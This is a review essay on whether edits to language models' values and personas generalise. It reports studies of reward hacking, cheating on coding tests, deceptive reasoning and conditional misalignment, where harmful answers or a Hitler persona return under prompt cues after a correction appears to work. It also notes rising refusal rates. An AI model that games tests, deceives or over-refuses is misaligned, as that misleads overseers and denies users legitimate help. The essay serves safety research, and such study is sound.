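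The same similarities helped predict whether a model would return to its trained values after an answer that violated them. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 64 different sets of six values. They then inserted a violating answer into the conversation, as if the model had written it, and had the user say "Tell me more." Models whose six values were more similar to each other returned to them more often, with a correlation of 0.43. When similarity was measured from the values' written definitions instead, the correlation was 0.12, which could be due to chance.

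Training a model on one value can change related values in ways a developer wouldn't want. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models trained to be more empathetic became more likely to promote conspiracy theories or give problematic advice, a change that a test of empathy alone would have missed.

### Rewarding good behaviour on one subject

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether good behaviour could spread as widely as bad behaviour does. They trained a model on ordinary data plus conversations, written by a language model, that called for fifteen beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, across twelve subjects. The comparison model was trained on the ordinary data alone.

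The model trained on beneficial traits scored higher on 44 of 53 separate tests, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 of the tests, and the model did significantly worse on three. Its scores on tests of science, mathematics, coding and instruction-following were no lower, so damage to the model is unlikely to explain the gains.

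To test how far the effect reached beyond the training subjects, the researchers trained a model with added conversations that were all about health. That model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, with an average gain of 11.3 points. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding problems rose from 0.136 to 0.400, and its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. The improvement on a general misalignment test, from 0.840 to 0.877, was small enough to be due to chance.

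The reverse experiment left all conversations about health and science out of training, and the model still improved on health tests. The two experiments are strong evidence that the effects of training on some subjects can carry over to others.

The rewards, rather than the conversations, seem to have caused the improvement. The model improved on seven of ten representative tests when rewarded for beneficial traits, but didn't improve significantly on any of them when rewarded for general helpfulness in the same conversations.

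Greater caution accounts for some of the change. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and its refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered. It might also have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. It did better on 14 of 16 tests built from real users' conversations, which should be harder to recognise as tests, though the average gain was only 3.6 points.

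The experiments vary the subject more than the value. A test for deception in coding has little in common with a conversation about medication, but both can depend on honesty, which the training rewarded. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this and treat it as part of their hypothesis that a few broad tendencies lie behind many kinds of good behaviour. On that view, their results show that a tendency can reach new subjects, not that training one value changes an unrelated one.

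They also tested whether the training limits how far the effects of later bad training spread. They fine-tuned the improved model on bad medical advice. The same advice had lowered an ordinary model's scores by 0.33 on health and 0.36 elsewhere, but it lowered the improved model's scores by 0.26 on health and only 0.10 elsewhere. However, the ordinary model had not been through reinforcement learning, so the benefit may come from reinforcement learning in general. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

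### From conversation to tools

A model that uses tools can run code, search for information or send messages, so its values affect what it does as well as what it says. Few studies have directly tested whether a value trained in conversation carries over to these tasks. The clearest test is in the same OpenAI study. The model trained on beneficial traits did better on an internal test of deceptive tool use, although the researchers had not specifically trained good behaviour with tools.

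Refusals again explain part of the gain, since the model refused 16.1 percentage points more often than the comparison model on that test. On the questions that neither model refused, it still scored 0.072 higher. It also improved on AgentHarm and PropensityBench, two public tests of harmful behaviour by AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks. These results suggest that good conduct can carry over from conversation to action, but they measure harmful behaviour in one company's model, so they don't show that a preference between tasks or outcomes would also carry over.

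The value matrix can't fill this gap, because when Liu and colleagues selected their 66 values, they removed any that a judge couldn't recognise in a single reply without tools. Mukherjee and colleagues tested only written advice, and Mazeika and colleagues gave their edited model no tasks with tools.

### Many subjects, one persona

An edit can affect what a model says on every subject without carrying over to other personas. If it changes only the default assistant character, as the strict reading of the persona selection model predicts, it will still appear in whatever that character talks about. Apart from a few persona prompts in the OpenAI study, these experiments trained and tested the models only as the default assistant.

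Suppose the developer of the invented model again trains the default assistant to value scathing restaurant reviews less, then tests it on scathing reviews of films and albums. All three kinds of review start with the same utilities, and the training changes only the assistant's local terms.

| | Restaurant review | Film review | Album review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant picks spreadsheet over review, before | 88% | 88% | 88% |
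| Assistant picks spreadsheet over review, after | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Cynic picks review over spreadsheet, before | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Cynic picks review over spreadsheet, after | 79% | 79% | 79% |

The edit passes on every subject, but the cynic still likes scathing reviews as much as before. Testing the assistant on ten more subjects would not reveal this. Such separation happens in real models, as some of the habits Zhao and colleagues trained hardly appeared outside their training prompt. Even for the default assistant, good results on new subjects do not rule out conditional misalignment, in which harmful behaviour returns when a prompt resembles the bad training examples.

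In one experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues varied the persona by placing a persona prompt before each conversation. They compared their two models' average scores on five tests of health and mental health.

| Persona prompt | Ordinary training | Beneficial traits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 | 0.060 |
| Helpful medical persona | 0.483 | 0.548 | 0.065 |
| Harmful medical persona | 0.144 | 0.336 | 0.192 |
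| Persona for disallowed mental health answers | 0.184 | 0.423 | 0.239 |

The training made three to four times as much difference under the harmful personas as it did with no persona prompt, so the edit appears to have carried over to them. The effect may have been larger partly because the harmful prompts lowered the ordinary model's scores, which left more room for a difference.

The trained model may also have declined to play the harmful characters. If it kept answering as the default assistant, its scores would stay high without any change in the characters. That would still protect users from anyone who tried such a prompt, but it wouldn't show that the trained values had reached another persona. To test that, researchers would need to use a persona that both models play and give them choices that the persona's prompt doesn't determine.

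## Can a correction pass its tests and leave the old behaviour in other contexts?

A corrected model can pass the usual tests and still behave badly when a prompt resembles the data that caused the problem. Dubiński and colleagues reported this conditional misalignment in April 2026 after each of three corrections: mixing good examples into the bad ones, training on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting, in which a prompt makes the bad behaviour acceptable while the model learns it.

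They mostly used training data known to cause emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow narrow training. Their main test has eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would do as ruler of the world. They asked each question 100 times and had GPT-4o score how well each answer fit human values, from 0 to 100. Coherent answers that scored below 30 counted as misaligned, so the test measures harmful answers rather than preferences.

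### Mixing good examples into the bad

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained something poisonous and every other dish was safe. They then asked the models each test question in its ordinary form and in a version about fish or the sea.

With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. It gave them 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% when the user wanted quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when the dinner party with historical figures served seafood. The researchers had removed answers that were recipes, so the harm had spread beyond cooking, but only when the question involved the sea or seafood. GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with only 10% poisonous recipes.

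In the experiment that mixed insecure code with chat, the good and bad examples differed in both subject and format. The cue was a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as a Python string.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, no cue | GPT-4o, cue | GPT-4.1, no cue | GPT-4.1, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

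Without the cue, a developer could hardly have distinguished a model trained on 90% insecure code from one trained on 20%. The cue didn't need to be exact. A note that the user was a professional Python programmer also raised the rate, though less than code templates did. The pattern also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1 when the bad data was security advice and the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner, which real users often make.

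### Training on good examples afterwards

A developer who discovers the problem late can train the finished model on good examples. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful chat answers. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. With the coding cue, the rate was about ten times higher but still only 0.41%, or three or four answers per model out of 800, concentrated on two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave none, so some misaligned behaviour remained, but this correction worked far better than mixing did.

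Much more of the old behaviour remained in a case from Anthropic. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to exploit flaws in how their work was graded, a habit called reward hacking, and had become more broadly misaligned. According to Dubiński and colleagues, RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts then brought misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task instead of just answering. MacDiarmid and colleagues called this context-dependent misalignment.

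The 70% is a share of the earlier rate, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.41%. Still, the result contrasts with OpenAI's finding that rewarding beneficial traits in conversation also improved behaviour when using tools. Anthropic's models had learned their bad behaviour through reinforcement learning, and the safety training used prompts unlike the tasks where that behaviour persisted. Either difference from OpenAI's experiment could explain why the correction didn't carry over to those tasks.

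Other studies of corrective fine-tuning have had mixed results. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) paired each of twelve kinds of misaligned training data with each of twelve kinds of corrective data. Most combinations left little misalignment on a broad test set, whether or not the corrective data was related to the original data. This is encouraging for ordinary use, but Dubiński and colleagues' models also appeared aligned on a broad test set while remaining misaligned in other contexts.

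*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to distrust corrections that seem to work quickly. A handful of good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but the researchers later traced most of that effect to differences in the length of the training responses. Once they evened out the lengths, they could push the models into misalignment and back repeatedly.

### Inoculation prompting

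Tan and colleagues introduced one version of this method in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). A developer adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour to each training example, then leaves it out when people use the model. In the paper's toy example, every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompts include an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learns to write in capitals but still answers in English. A team in an Anthropic fellowship programme applied the same idea to models that learn to cheat on coding tests, by adding a request to cheat to every training prompt.

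The persona selection model predicts that this should work, and the earlier experiment with requests for flawed code seemed to confirm it. The users in that data wanted the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

Dubiński and colleagues tested models trained on that same data and found that some of the harm remained but was hidden. GPT-4.1 again gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when the researchers presented the questions as material for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. GPT-4o was barely affected, at 0.3%.

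They also trained eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code under a system prompt that described the assistant as malicious. Restoring that prompt brought back harmful answers, which is weak evidence by itself because such answers fit the prompt's description of the assistant. But prompts with instructions to be honest or seek the truth also brought them back. Those prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

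Inoculating against a character gave the most extreme result. The training data contained 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, among 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 answers shared an unusual format. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in that format said they were Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers trained ten more models with an inoculating instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. In nine of them, the persona largely disappeared without a system prompt. With the instruction restored, those nine said they were Hitler almost every time.

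An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also revived the persona in many answers. When a prompt asked the model to be funny when roleplaying, some of the nine models never claimed to be Hitler, while others claimed it up to 90% of the time. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona completely unless the model was given that prompt or a close variant of it.

The rate of harmful answers changed much less than the name did. The inoculated models gave harmful answers 6% of the time without a system prompt and 13% with the inoculation prompt. Models without inoculation gave them 11% of the time without a system prompt. A model can therefore take on a different identity in a context without its conduct changing to match.

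*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also found that opposite instructions acted as cues. Its inoculation prompts were built around an invented word. The models often still showed misaligned behaviour when the prompt was negated or the word was replaced with English synonyms, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. The models seem to have learned to react more to the word's presence than to the sentence's meaning.

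### Learning from the model's own answers

The training answers in those experiments came from other sources, such as another model. Reinforcement learning instead trains a model on its own answers, which researchers call on-policy training. This might make inoculation safer, because training has less to change if the prompt alone is enough to make the model give the bad answers.

To test this, Dubiński and colleagues prompted models to answer trivia questions wrongly. They then fine-tuned each model under the same prompt, either on its own wrong answers or on another model's. They repeated the experiments with classroom requests for insecure code and for bad security advice. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to the eight test questions when a cue from training was present.

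| Model and training data | Another model's answers | Its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, wrong trivia answers | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, wrong trivia answers | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, wrong trivia answers | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for a class | 8.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice for a class | 11.6% | 0% |

Training on a model's own answers helped in four of these cases and made almost no difference for Qwen. A finer test suggests that the benefit varies with how probable the answers are under the model being trained. The researchers collected wrong answers from five models and grouped them by the probability that model assigned to them. For DeepSeek, misalignment under the inoculation prompt rose from 0.2% with the most probable group to 8.7% with the fourth most probable, then fell to 7.4% with the least probable.

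Written reasoning may also help. DeepSeek's rate under the cue was 3.1% after training on another model's wrong answers with the reasoning behind them, and 6.3% after training on the same answers without the reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues also compare both figures with the 18.4% in the table, but the answers used for that figure had at most eight words and the newer ones had at least twenty. As with the quick corrections in *An Emergent Mirage*, length could account for part of the drop from 18.4%. Reasoning did not help Qwen, whose rate was 17.0%.

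These results matter because Anthropic has begun to use inoculation prompting in training its Claude models, according to Dubiński and colleagues. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning. It may have worked so well because their models learned from their own answers and reasoned in writing. But they tested the models without the inoculation prompt, so the result doesn't show how the models behave when given a similar prompt again.

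*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) likewise found that models inoculated during reward hacking scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. The paper also reports an attempt to give a model the underlying belief directly, by training it on documents in which reward hacking is compatible with good conduct. The model then expressed this belief far more often, even in debate and under adversarial prompts, but the training did not inoculate it against the broader misalignment. A developer who tested the correction only by asking the model about its beliefs would have thought it had succeeded.

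### Cues that nobody chose

A model can also learn to behave differently in different contexts when nobody is trying to correct it. Developers assemble training data from many separate collections, each meant to teach one thing, and each with accidental patterns of wording and format. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) show in *Chunky Post-Training* that models learn to use these patterns as signals for how to behave.

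One of their examples is Claude Haiku 4.5, which often rejects correct sums. It disagreed in all 20 attempts when asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Claude's training data isn't public, so the researchers looked for causes in Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is public.

About 11,000 of Tülu 3's training prompts teach it to push back against users. Roughly 250 of them are questions about when someone invented a thing that person did not invent, and the model learns to reject the premise. After this training, it also rejected the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The collection was a correction meant to make the model agree less readily, but it partly taught the model to reject a certain form of question. When Murray and colleagues retrained models with fewer of those examples, or with added examples that accepted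 true claims, the false denials became rarer.

Other cues had even less to do with the task. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding collection. Formal language sometimes makes the model answer in code when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Writing mathematics problems in LaTeX, a typesetting format, made the model 50% more likely to try to use a software tool it doesn't have.

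Later training generally didn't remove the habits that Murray and colleagues tracked. Tülu 3's developers released versions of the model after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning, and the habits grew stronger in some stages and weaker in others. In earlier research, from 2024, behaviour deliberately tied to a trigger also survived several kinds of safety training.

Extra text before the question weakened the habits. Even with ten examples of wrongful denial in the conversation, Tülu 3 was less likely to deny a true claim than with no examples. A test that uses a long system prompt could therefore miss a habit that appears when users ask a question with no text before it.

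### Taught when to behave, or weakened everywhere?

A correction could produce this pattern by teaching the model *when* to behave well. It could also weaken the bad tendency everywhere, enough to remove it on ordinary questions but not on prompts with cues, where it was stronger to begin with. Dubiński and colleagues favour something close to the first explanation. They suggest that bad training data changes both the model's general tendencies and its responses to particular features of the prompt, and that corrections mostly reverse the general change. In the toy model, such a correction would lower the shared term and leave much of the local term in place.

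The probit scale allows a rough comparison of the two explanations. If a correction weakens the tendency equally everywhere, the rates with and without the cue should fall by the same amount on this scale. The starting rates below come from the original emergent misalignment study, which used its own coding cues, so the calculation is only approximate.

| Training of GPT-4o | No cue | Cue | Fall in units, no cue | Fall in units, cue |
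|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 20% | 65% | | |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | Over 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | 0.1% or less | 0.41% | At least 2.2 | 3.0 |

Mixing lowered the tendency much more without the cue than with it, which suggests that the model learned to make its behaviour depend on the cue. If mixing had weakened the tendency equally in both contexts, about 2.3% of answers to ordinary questions would have been misaligned, several times the observed rate. Training on good examples afterwards greatly lowered the tendency in both contexts, so a general weakening explains that result better. But the last row is based on a handful of misaligned answers, and a few more or fewer would change it noticeably.

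The Hitler experiment on inoculation is hard to explain by weakening alone. When instructed to adopt an unexpected character, models trained *without* inoculation never identified as Hitler, while inoculated models nearly always did. Weakening can't raise a rate from zero to almost 100%, so the training must have tied the persona to the instruction. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) shows that training under a fixed prompt can tie a trait to that prompt even if the prompt's content is arbitrary. The trait may then fail to appear without the prompt.

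If that were the whole explanation, a meaningless prompt would protect a model as well as a meaningful one. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested this on three models with 6.9 billion parameters. Prompts that asked for the bad trait reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did, and the strongest lowered it from about 7% to 0.3% or less. Some of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present during the test, as we would expect from weakening.

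Some of Dubiński and colleagues' figures show the same thing. In their trivia experiment, DeepSeek models trained without inoculation gave misaligned answers 17.9% to 24.9% of the time under the inoculation prompt, while inoculated models did so at most 8.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 64.1% of the time under the classroom framing, compared with 8.0% if the training prompts had requested the flaws for a class. The researchers note in the corrections' favour that most of them also lower the rate under cues. Corrections may therefore still be worth using if developers don't treat a clean test as proof that the old behaviour is gone.

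Both processes therefore seem to occur, in proportions that depend on the correction. Mixing and inoculation seem to teach a model much about when to behave, while plenty of good training afterwards can weaken the tendency to behave badly even when the cue is present. Anthropic's agentic tests suggest that this weakening may not occur when the good examples are all of one kind.

### Finding the cues and training them away

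The wording of a prompt doesn't reliably predict whether it will bring a behaviour back. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for a better predictor in the model's hidden states. They inoculated two Qwen models against several kinds of harmful advice. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time when the inoculation prompt was restored.

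They then tried many other system prompts and measured how similar the model's activations just before its answer were to the average activations on the training examples. In the smaller model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how often a prompt revived the behaviour, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts of the prompts. For a harmless habit of writing in capitals, the correlation was 0.90 for activations and −0.24 for text.

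This fits shard theory but doesn't test it in advance, because Kwon and colleagues measured the activations after fine-tuning. The activations may be similar because the model is about to behave badly. The method also only ranks prompts that somebody has already thought of.

When developers know the cue, they can train against it. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, recorded inoculated models' answers without the inoculation prompt, then trained the models to give the same answers with the prompt included. Misalignment under the prompt fell to near zero in three models, and paraphrases and indirect references no longer triggered it. This approach suits inoculation because the developer wrote the prompt and so knows the cue.

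If nobody has noticed the bad data, developers don't know which cue to train against, and adding more of the usual good examples may not help. In *ContextLift* (2026), using the same safety examples twice still left between 22.1% and 59.1% of answers misaligned under cues, which was no better than using a general pool of safety data. The paper proposes safety examples set in contexts taken from the fine-tuning data, whether or not that data is harmful. This still left some misalignment on prompts whose cue implied a request in the harmful subject.

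### Would an old preference come back too?

None of these studies tested a corrected model's choices between options, so they don't show whether an edited preference returns under a cue, but they make it plausible. Writing in capitals and rejecting correct sums both depended on features of the prompt, so a behaviour needn't be harmful to become conditional. But the largest effects came from data that suggested a whole character, such as a malicious assistant or Hitler. An edit that makes a model like one kind of task slightly less may not suggest any character, so there may be less for a cue to bring back.

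Forced choices would also be a more sensitive test. Harmful answers are so rare in a corrected model that counting them can miss large differences. A fall from −3 to −4 on the probit scale lowers the rate from 0.13% to 0.003%, and 800 answers would probably include one harmful answer at the first rate and none at the second. A fall of the same size is easy to see in choices with rates closer to 50%.

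The developer who lowered the default assistant's utility for that review could repeat the choices in settings that resemble the data that produced the old preference, such as a newspaper's page template. If the assistant still picks the spreadsheet over the review 99% of the time there, the correction has held. A rate of 88% would mean the old preference had fully returned.

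## Can the context be held fixed instead of editing every context?

If an edit works only in the default assistant persona, a developer could try to keep the model in that persona. The edit wouldn't need to work for the cynic or the villain if the model never fully became either. This strategy is most attractive if the strict reading of the persona selection model is right and training changes only the assistant character. Two existing methods could do this. One limits the model's activations while it runs, and the other trains a character into the weights so that prompts can't easily dislodge it. The main tests of both methods measured harmful answers or a character's style, not choices between tasks or outcomes.

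### Finding the Assistant Axis

Limiting the activations requires a measure of how far a model has moved from the default assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues derived one in *The Assistant Axis* from Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, and had another model write five system prompts for each. Pairing each prompt with the same 240 questions gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model sorted the answers by whether the model being tested played the role fully, somewhat or not at all.

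The researchers then averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens of a role's answers and called the result the role's vector. Some roles had two vectors, one for full and one for partial role-play, so each model had between 377 and 463 in total.

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards, ghosts and tricksters to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was about 3% of the way from the consultants' end to the other. On each of the next nine directions, it was at least 27% of the way in from either end.

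The Assistant Axis itself comes from a subtraction:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

The vector is the model's average activation as the default assistant minus its average activation across the fully played roles. It points in roughly the same direction as the main component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer. Lu and colleagues recommend the subtraction because the main component might represent something else in another model.

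Steering along the axis changes who the model claims to be. Qwen was prompted to act as a debugger and asked its name. Without steering, it answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When steered away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience.

### What moves a model away from the assistant

Lu and colleagues tested how models move along the axis during a conversation by having other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the assistant's end when helping with coding or writing. They moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, although nobody had asked for a different character.

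The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell relative to the assistant's range. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept the model in that range, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away. The model can also move back, as Qwen did in one conversation when the user asked practical questions after it had agreed to play a broker of inside information. After it returned, it refused a request about a fake passport in half of the reruns.

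Coding may stabilise a model's persona less over longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in long agentic coding sessions and reports that they drifted from their usual persona, some almost immediately and others after tens of steps, though one hardly drifted. Compacting the earlier conversation did not reliably undo the drift, but adding an "anchor" made every model sound more like the deployed assistant.

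Distance from the assistant is only a rough guide to harm. In Lu and colleagues' tests, its correlation with the rate of harmful answers on the next turn was between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers when playing the demon.

### Capping the activations

Activation capping keeps a model from moving too far along the axis. At each chosen layer, the method measures the activation's component along the axis and raises it if it falls below a threshold τ:

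$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is that component, with *v* scaled to length 1. If the threshold is 5, the method adds 3*v* when the component is 2 and nothing when it is 7.

Lu and colleagues set the threshold at the 25th percentile of a large sample of answers, which was close to the default assistant's average. They capped eight layers in Qwen (46 to 53 of 64) and sixteen in Llama (56 to 71 of 80), at every token. They tested this on 1,100 combinations of a harmful persona prompt and a question. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in both models, without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

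The persona prompts drew harmful answers from the three uncapped models 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, so even after a 60% reduction, a capped model would still give harmful answers in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. The researchers also chose the layers and threshold based on results from these same tests, which probably makes the figures somewhat optimistic, but they also replayed several other conversations with the chosen settings. In one, uncapped Qwen told a user with growing delusions that they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", while capped Qwen hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour.

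The cap may not need to cover the whole conversation. In a small experiment in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), capping Qwen while it wrote its answers, but not while it processed the user's messages, kept the answers near the assistant's end.

### Training the character into the weights

Maiya and colleagues instead change the default character. They begin with a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements, such as a humorous assistant's promise to find some levity in serious subjects. In the first stage, called distillation, a smaller model learns this character from a larger model's answers through DPO.

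In the next stage, introspection, the smaller model writes its own training data. It produces 10,000 reflections on its character, including letters to an earlier version of itself and encyclopedia-style biographies, and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these texts adds details that aren't in the constitution. For instance, a nonchalant version of Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

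To test whether the character would persist, the researchers added one of eight instructions to each of 500 ordinary prompts. One instruction was "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." Another was to respond in the style of a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. A classifier then predicted which of the eleven characters each answer came from.

Characters created by a system prompt often disappeared, and the model went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steered characters held up much better in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B but poorly in Qwen2.5 7B. Steering may have been at a disadvantage in Qwen because the researchers tuned its strength by hand for each model. The trained characters were the most recognisable on average, and adding introspection to distillation worked better than distillation alone.

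In another test, the original model gave the first answer in its usual voice, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model continued. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of a character's answers it finds with how often it is right when it names that character. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would give about 0.09. The last two columns show how often a judge model found the fully trained model's answers more coherent than those of a prompted or steered model.

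| Model | F1, distillation only | F1, full training | More coherent than prompted | More coherent than steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 89.2% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 93.4% | 94.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 56.5% | 82.1% |

Maiya and colleagues report little effect on general abilities, except in the malicious character, whose constitution calls for misleading answers. Their results include at least one other exception, a drop in Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 54.7% to about 47.5% in both of the benevolent characters they tested.

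The main weakness of these tests is that they measure how recognisable a character is, so a sarcastic refusal and a polite one count as different characters even if both models would choose the same tasks. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that relying on classifiers and judge models may introduce bias and circularity, and co-author Nathan Lambert wrote on Interconnects that the classifier method needs more work. The eight instructions also ask the model only to drop its character, not to adopt a different one. A model that stays sarcastic when told to be neutral might still become a cynic when told to play one.

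### The persona has to be right already

Keeping a model in its default assistant character also preserves any flaws that character has. Lu and colleagues describe building a good persona and stabilising it as separate tasks, and warn that the assistant could have unwanted associations.

The axis also isn't specific to the assistant that a developer has edited. When Lu and colleagues used it to steer versions of Gemma and Llama that had no chat training, the models increasingly described themselves in supportive roles such as therapist or consultant. The cap therefore seems to hold a model near a general type, the helpful professional, and two assistants with opposite views on restaurant reviews could both fit that type.

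Character training can give the assistant new values, but it is itself a goal edit and has side effects. *Character training side effects* took models trained on different constitutions and tested each one against the others' constitutions. Most had acquired the intended values, but other values had changed too.

### The cost to role-play

Users often have good reasons to want the model to play another character, such as writing a villain's dialogue or rehearsing a difficult negotiation. *The Assistant Axis* says that capping doesn't prevent role-play altogether. The capped Qwen still agreed to play the broker of inside information, but suggested ethical alternatives or refused when the user asked for something illegal. This evidence comes from one conversation, and none of the four ability tests measured fiction or acting.

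A cap strong enough to block a persona could also make the model's stories worse, even when the user doesn't ask it to play anyone. *Many Are My Names* (2026) identified internal features that push a model towards narrative and away from the assistant. These features also moved the model towards role-play on a scale built much like the Assistant Axis. The paper suggests that a model may use some of the same mechanisms to tell a story as to play a persona.

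A developer could switch the cap off whenever a user asks the model to play a character, but the edit would then be unprotected in the contexts where it is most likely to fail. Character training has a related problem. A model that stays sarcastic when a user asks for a neutral tone counts as robust by Maiya and colleagues' measure, even though it fails to follow a reasonable request.

### The same persona in different tasks

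A model can remain the default assistant and still behave differently from one task to another. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested ten of Maiya and colleagues' characters on a new kind of task, in which each model worked with simulated tools instead of chatting and finished by sending an email. The same classifier then predicted the character from the email's text.

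The classifier's F1 score fell from 0.86–0.94 in chat to 0.29–0.55 in the emails, although no prompt had asked for another persona. A follow-up in which the models drafted an email without the tools showed that most of the drop came from the tool-use setting and some from writing an email. The classifier was trained on chat answers, so it may have missed some characters that a human reader would have noticed, but the tools alone still made a large difference.

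Ordinary questions can cause similar failures. Researchers at Anthropic have looked for natural queries that make a model seriously violate its intended character. They describe such failures as rare enough to escape standard tests but common enough to appear when many people use a model. A coding template might also revive a supposedly corrected behaviour without moving the model away from the assistant's end of the axis, in which case a cap on that axis would have no effect.

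### Testing an edit and a hold together

To test the strategy directly, researchers could edit a preference in the default assistant, hold the persona fixed, and measure the model's choices under prompts that ask for other characters. They would need four versions of the model: one with the edit, one with the persona held fixed, one with both, and one with neither.

To see why, suppose that in the invented model the edit lowers the assistant's utility for the scathing review by one unit and leaves the cynic's unchanged. The table shows how often the model picks the review over the spreadsheet task when it is prompted to be the cynic. Under a full hold, the model chooses as the default assistant would. Under a half hold, its utilities are midway between the assistant's and the cynic's.

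| | No hold | Half hold | Full hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 79% | 42% | 12% |
| Edited as assistant | 79% | 24% | 1% |

The rate falls from 79% in the unedited model without a hold to 1% in the edited model with a full hold. Most of that drop comes from the hold, which lowers the rate to 12% without any edit. A developer who compared only the 79% and 1% figures might credit the edit with the whole drop. The test should also check whether the model still sounds like the cynic, since the ideal hold would preserve the voice and change only the choices.

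Capping might do the reverse, changing how a model writes but not which task it chooses. Gilg and colleagues' experiments suggest that Gemma 3 27B has chosen between tasks by a little past the halfway point of its layers. Lu and colleagues' caps begin about 70% of the way through Qwen and Llama. If those models choose as Gemma does, the cap could come too late to affect the choice. Capping earlier layers as well would test this. Lu and colleagues did not measure preferences between tasks, and they leave the link between a model's activations and its preferences to future work.

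No one seems to have published the full test. The closest study is *Social Priors*, in which Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on invented documents about people who use AI. In one version the users mostly wanted to help others, and in another they mostly wanted to exploit them. The researchers then had the models play a game in which a player can send up to $10 to a partner, the amount triples, and the partner decides how much to return.

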